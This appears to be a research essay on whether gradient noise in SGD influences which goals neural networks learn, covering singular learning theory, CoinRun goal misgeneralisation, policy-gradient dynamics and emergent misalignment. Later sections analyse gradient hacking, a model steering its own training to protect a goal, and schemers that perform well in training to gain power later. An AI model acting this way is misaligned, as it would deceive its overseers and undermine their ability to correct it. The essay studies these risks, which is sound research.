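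Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures the room around a minimum by the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^c, where c is the local learning coefficient, so a smaller c means more room. An ordinary isolated minimum with n weights has c = n/2, and each perfectly level direction lowers c by ½. The architecture affects c because it determines which weights produce which function.

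Neither the architecture nor the volume of parameter space that a function occupies changes with the batch size. If different batch sizes lead to lastingly different networks at the same learning rate, something else must contribute. Vyas and colleagues found such differences when data was repeated but not in a single pass. Large deterministic steps may also contribute. Geiping and colleagues help to separate their effect from that of gradient variance by comparing training with and without the gradient penalty at the same high learning rate. The architecture and full-batch training were enough to reach 93.75% accuracy without the penalty, and adding the penalty raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points to 95.54%.

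Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to connect the volume explanation to the dynamics of SGD. They start from experiments in which Mingard and colleagues found similarities between SGD and Bayesian sampling, which favors regions of weight space that fit the data well and have large volume. In their theory, SGD moves through weight space like a particle through a porous material, and the local learning coefficient helps determine how fast it spreads. The resulting distribution is the Bayesian posterior raised to a power, because SGD cannot reach all regions equally easily.

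Researchers trained many identical small networks on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD reached one cluster more often than Bayesian sampling did. After the researchers corrected for this difference with a formula from their theory, the two distributions almost agreed. But they set the formula's scale by comparing its predictions with the observed SGD solutions, so the agreement is partly a result of fitting. The theory also assumes large batches and a single diffusion coefficient within each region, so it leaves out the local variation in noise that produces a noise-induced drift.

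Hennick and De Baerdemacker also continued training three small language models, with 1 to 33 million parameters, on their original data. The distance the weights had moved grew as time to the power 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49, whereas Brownian motion, which assumes independent random kicks, gives 0.5. The weights of two models therefore spread more slowly than Brownian motion predicts. A porous landscape could cause this, but so could shuffling the data, which makes the gradient noise largely cancel over each epoch in flat directions.

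## Learned goals in agents and fine-tuned language models

An argument that gradient noise influences a system's goals needs four claims:

1. Several goals fit the training data equally well.
2. The weights that produce these goals differ in gradient noise or sharpness, and training can move between them without a large rise in loss.
3. The noise lasts long enough for the drift to carry the weights from one goal to another.
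4. The system then behaves differently in situations outside its training.

The robot's charger always stood beside a red door. If the robot's network simply adds a signal for the charger to an equal signal for the door, noise cannot shift the balance between them, as with shape and background. If one signal is fainter, noise can shift it, as label noise did in sparse regression. Whether noise favours a goal therefore depends on how the network represents that goal, which researchers rarely know.

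### Modular networks and gradient hacking

Wentworth derived the low-noise drift hoping to explain modularity, the division of a network into parts that do separate jobs. The conjecture is that SGD favours networks whose parts match the separate parts of their environment. Intuitively, SGD keeps structures that help consistently and loses those that help only some of the time, because it erodes them when they don't help. Wentworth did not derive this from the drift formula.

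In a modular version of the linear network with two outputs, each hidden unit feeds one output. Rotating the hidden layer (replacing W₁ by RW₁ and W₂ by W₂Rᵀ, where R is a rotation) makes both units feed both outputs. The rotation changes neither the function nor the total gradient variance, which depends only on lengths that a rotation preserves. A preference for low noise therefore does not favour the modular version. In the nonlinear network that Gatmiry and colleagues studied, label noise leads to an unspecialised solution, in which every neuron contributes equally to every training answer.

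Other results partly support the conjecture. Label noise can select a rule that uses few features, and stochastic collapse can remove neurons. But a network can use fewer parts without dividing tasks among them, and the conjecture remains untested in networks large enough to perform several distinct tasks.

Gradient hacking is when a model steers its own training, for instance to protect a goal that training would otherwise remove. In a comment on Wentworth's post, adamShimi imagined a strong form in which the model makes its gradient nearly the same on every example. The gradient variance would then be close to zero, so adamShimi suggested that SGD might favour such models, if they are possible at all. The modified loss for SGD with shuffled data supports this suggestion because it penalizes this variance.

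Equal gradients would not protect a goal, however. If every example has the same gradient g, every batch moves the weights by −ηg, and SGD descends the loss as directly as full-batch training would. The weights stop changing only if the gradient is zero on every example. Every exact fit has this property, whatever goal it produces, so low noise gives a gradient hacker no advantage over an honest model that fits equally well. Noise can hold weights in place against the slope of the loss, as in stochastic collapse, but the neurons it holds there are inactive or copies of one another, so they add no separate goal.

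EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* treats the training loss as a fixed function of the weights, with the data built in. A model therefore cannot reshape the loss landscape and can only occupy a place in it where descending the loss also serves its own objective. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a long attempt to build such a model by hand, which produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists.

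### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

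Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels largely prevented agents from learning the wrong goal. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that a policy with the wrong goal earns nearly the maximum reward when situations that separate the two goals are rare.

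In the earlier numerical example, Wentworth's noise term was 0.0005 and the loss gradient was 0.1. If the levels that separate the goals have a gradient of 0.1 and make up 2% of training, they contribute 0.002 on average, four times the noise term. With these rough numbers, noise could outweigh the data only if fewer than one level in 200 separated the goals.

The CoinRun agents behaved the same way across several random seeds, which counts against purely random selection. Langosco and colleagues attribute such outcomes mainly to the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, which may favour goals that are simpler or that bring reward more often. A noise-induced drift would also act in the same direction in every run, so the consistency doesn't rule out a noise-induced preference.

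### When the agent's actions set the noise

A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data, so changing its weights also changes what it learns from, whereas in supervised learning the data stay fixed as the weights change. Policy-gradient methods, including the one used for CoinRun, make an action more likely when it earns more reward than a reference level.

The simplest case is an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions. Let p be the probability that it chooses the better one, Δ the difference between the average rewards, and 1 the variance of each reward. The agent's preference is z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, derives an SDE for this case. With one step counted as time η, it is

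dz = 2Δp(1 − p) dt + 2√(ηp(1 − p)) dW

The drift and the noise both depend on the choice probabilities, and both vanish as the agent settles on one action. They vanish even if that action is the worse one, because an agent that never tries the alternative learns nothing about it. An agent can therefore shape its own training by avoiding certain actions, without elaborate control over its gradients.

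The drift and the squared noise shrink together, so their ratio stays constant. For an agent that starts with p = ½, the probability that p ever falls to 1% is therefore

99^(−Δ/η)

For Δ = 0.1, this is 1% at a learning rate of 0.1 and 40% at a learning rate of 0.5. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves that the agent eventually settles on the best action at any constant learning rate. But if η exceeds Δ, the average time to recover from such a low point is infinite, so a finite training run can easily end with the wrong action.

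With more actions, the learning rate may have to be much lower. Lattimore studies a case with many bad actions and two good ones whose rewards differ by a small Δ. As the agent abandons the bad actions, its preferences for the two good ones grow unequally. Unless the learning rate is around Δ² or less, policy gradient comes to favor one of them at random, and the agent may choose the slightly worse action for a very long time. Jia and Ouyang allow higher learning rates, up to 2Δ divided by the number of actions, but their bound on the lost reward contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions.

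If two goals require different actions but earn the same average reward, z does not change on average. The agent is then equally likely to reach a 99% preference for either action first, even if one reward is noisier. The noise does affect how long the preference lasts. Suppose the reward variance is 4 for action A and 1 for action B. An agent that almost always chooses A changes its preference mainly through its occasional trials of B, whose rewards vary less. The variance of each update is therefore about a quarter as large at a 99% preference for A as at a 99% preference for B, so the agent tends to stay with A nearly four times as long.

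The SDE can also fail to predict which action the policy ends up choosing. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. The algorithm subtracts a number, the baseline, from every reward, which changes the variance of the gradient but not its average. Baselines equally far above and below the one that minimizes variance give gradients with the same variance, so with two actions they lead to the same SDE.

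Yet Chung and colleagues proved that the outcomes differ if the distance is greater than 1 and the rewards are 1 and 0. With the lower baseline, the agent can choose the worse action forever, because each choice makes that action more likely. With the higher baseline, its preference for the better action exceeds any given value at some point. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise suggests that baselines may help less by reducing variance than by making agents slower to commit to an action.

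In simulations with the same rewards and a baseline of −1, the share of runs that ended on the worse action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. This shows directly that the learning rate can change which behaviour an agent acquires. However, the two actions had different rewards throughout training, whereas in the original CoinRun levels, getting the coin and running to the end required the same actions. The choice of actions therefore could not separate the two goals, and noise could favour one goal only through the weights that represent the goals.

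### How goals develop during training

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained agents to move a mouse to cheese on a grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of the levels and in a random place in the rest. The agents typically passed through three stages. At first they moved up or left at random. Then they headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally they went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

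The researchers estimated the local learning coefficient at each stage for 25 agents. The averages were 28, 126 and 329, so each new behaviour had less room around it in weight space. Their theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner that trades reward against room. After n episodes, it prefers the roomier of two solutions if

(difference in coefficients) > (n / ln n) × (difference in average reward)

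The coefficients of the last two stages differ by about 203. If corner-seeking earned 0.01 less reward on average, the learner would still prefer it until about 250,000 episodes. The theory can therefore explain an unintended goal early in training without noise-induced drift, but how closely SGD follows the theory is an open question.

After the agents had learned to go straight to the cheese, the estimated coefficient gradually fell, while their behaviour hardly changed and their goal on these levels stayed the same. Gradient noise could cause this slow movement towards simpler weights, but the experiments did not vary the noise separately, so they cannot show whether it did.

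Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the order of training in agents that learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested 108 such agents on 276 pairs of objects. For 90% of the pairs left out of the fit, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often, so the agents' preferences were largely coherent in situations they had never encountered.

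Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences substantially. Shape generally mattered more than colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, however, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so neither feature is always preferred.

Brown and Young then predicted the agents' preferences with a small model that raises the expected reward by smooth gradient ascent on a few hidden variables. The model's predictions were accurate even though it contains no gradient noise, which suggests that noise need not have a large effect in these mazes. But the model's fitted settings could hide a systematic drift, and the experiment used only one agent per training sequence, so it does not measure how much repeated runs would vary.

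### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller data set. Doing this with narrowly harmful examples can make a language model's behaviour harmful across unrelated subjects, which surprised experts (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*). Researchers first saw this emergent misalignment after training a model to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports it after training on incorrect advice in several fields, slightly more often when the errors were subtle than obvious.

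At least two solutions could fit such data. A model could give bad advice only in the trained field, or it could become harmful in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. That fits the idea that training prefers the general solution, but measuring a solution's stability does not show that gradient noise carried the model there. Also, in the deep linear networks, noise can favour the less stable of two solutions when some outputs are noisier than others.

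Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether the course of training matters. They fine-tuned a language model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using 29 schedules in which the learning rate fell smoothly, restarted, or rose and fell in cycles (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). They looked for pairs of runs in which the model with the lower training loss also behaved better on unrelated questions. Such a pair might have reached two different solutions, one narrower than the other.

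On the 24 questions from the original research, the largest such gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale. It shrank as the researchers added questions, to between 1.5 and 4.1 points with 200 or more. The reduction in a run's training loss predicted its misalignment much better than its schedule did. The researchers concluded that the schedules had not led to meaningfully different solutions.

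This is evidence against a large effect of the learning-rate schedule, but a weak test of slow drift. The runs lasted about 300 steps, with learning rates of 0.00001 or 0.00003. In the two-weight network, Adam reduces u − v by a fraction of about η²/2 per step. At the higher rate, 300 steps would remove about one ten-millionth of that difference, or about a tenth of a percent if the weights were around 0.01 instead of 1. These runs may therefore have been too short for such a drift to matter. Changing the schedule also changes both the noise and the size of the deterministic steps, so even a large gap could have come from either.

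*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but that most of this effect came from a difference in response length. With the lengths evened out, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Any comparison of noise levels would have to control for such superficial features of the data.

No published experiment appears to have varied only the batch size or the gradient noise and then recorded which of several well-fitting goals a system learned. For language models, Zhang and colleagues' experiments with learning-rate schedules come closest. A clearer test would be to train CoinRun agents from many seeds at one learning rate, add different amounts of gradient noise without changing the average gradient, and compare agents that earn the same training reward.

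### Does training favour schemers?

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers models that perform well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith put the probability of this at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human-level, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has been trained in common ways on long, varied tasks.

One argument for expecting schemers is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since almost any such goal gives a model a reason to behave well until it has more power. Models that behave well for other reasons have a narrower range of goals. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of the argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then without a strong reason to expect a Y, one is much more likely to get an X. A looser version doesn't rely on an exact count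 and claims only that scheming deserves substantial probability unless training selects against it.

If training favours simple goals, it may also favour schemers, because the wide range of goals they could have may include some that are simpler than the intended goal. However, a schemer has to use some of its computation to work out how to behave in training, which an honest model does not need to do.

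In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks overfit massively. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually generalise. They also object to treating all goals as equally likely and doubt that a model has inner goals separate from its behaviour.

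The CoinRun results give each side some support. A huge number of goals fitted the training levels, but agents trained with different seeds learned the same simple one, so counting the possible goals would have been a poor way to predict what they learned. However, that goal was not the intended one, even though the reward was correct.

A preference caused by noise would be most relevant to the assumption that nothing in training favours one kind of goal. Noise can make some solutions far more likely than others, so the number of solutions of each kind does not by itself determine which kind training is likely to find. But the preference could raise or lower the probability of scheming. Finding out which would require comparing the gradient noise and sharpness of schemers with those of honest models that perform equally well, and no one has made these measurements.

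Gradient noise could provide a mechanism for the simplicity argument, but a model that uses few features or neurons does not necessarily have a goal with a short description. The reply about overfitting does not depend on random noise, since Geiping and colleagues obtained nearly the same accuracy with full-batch training. Gradient noise also does not settle whether models have inner goals.

Noise would also be of little help in predicting which goal a schemer has. The weights that connect its goal to its good behaviour receive gradients during training. But if many hidden goals would lead to exactly the same behaviour, the weights that only determine which of those goals it has receive no gradient from any example, so gradient noise cannot move them. Only weight decay would change them, by slowly shrinking them.
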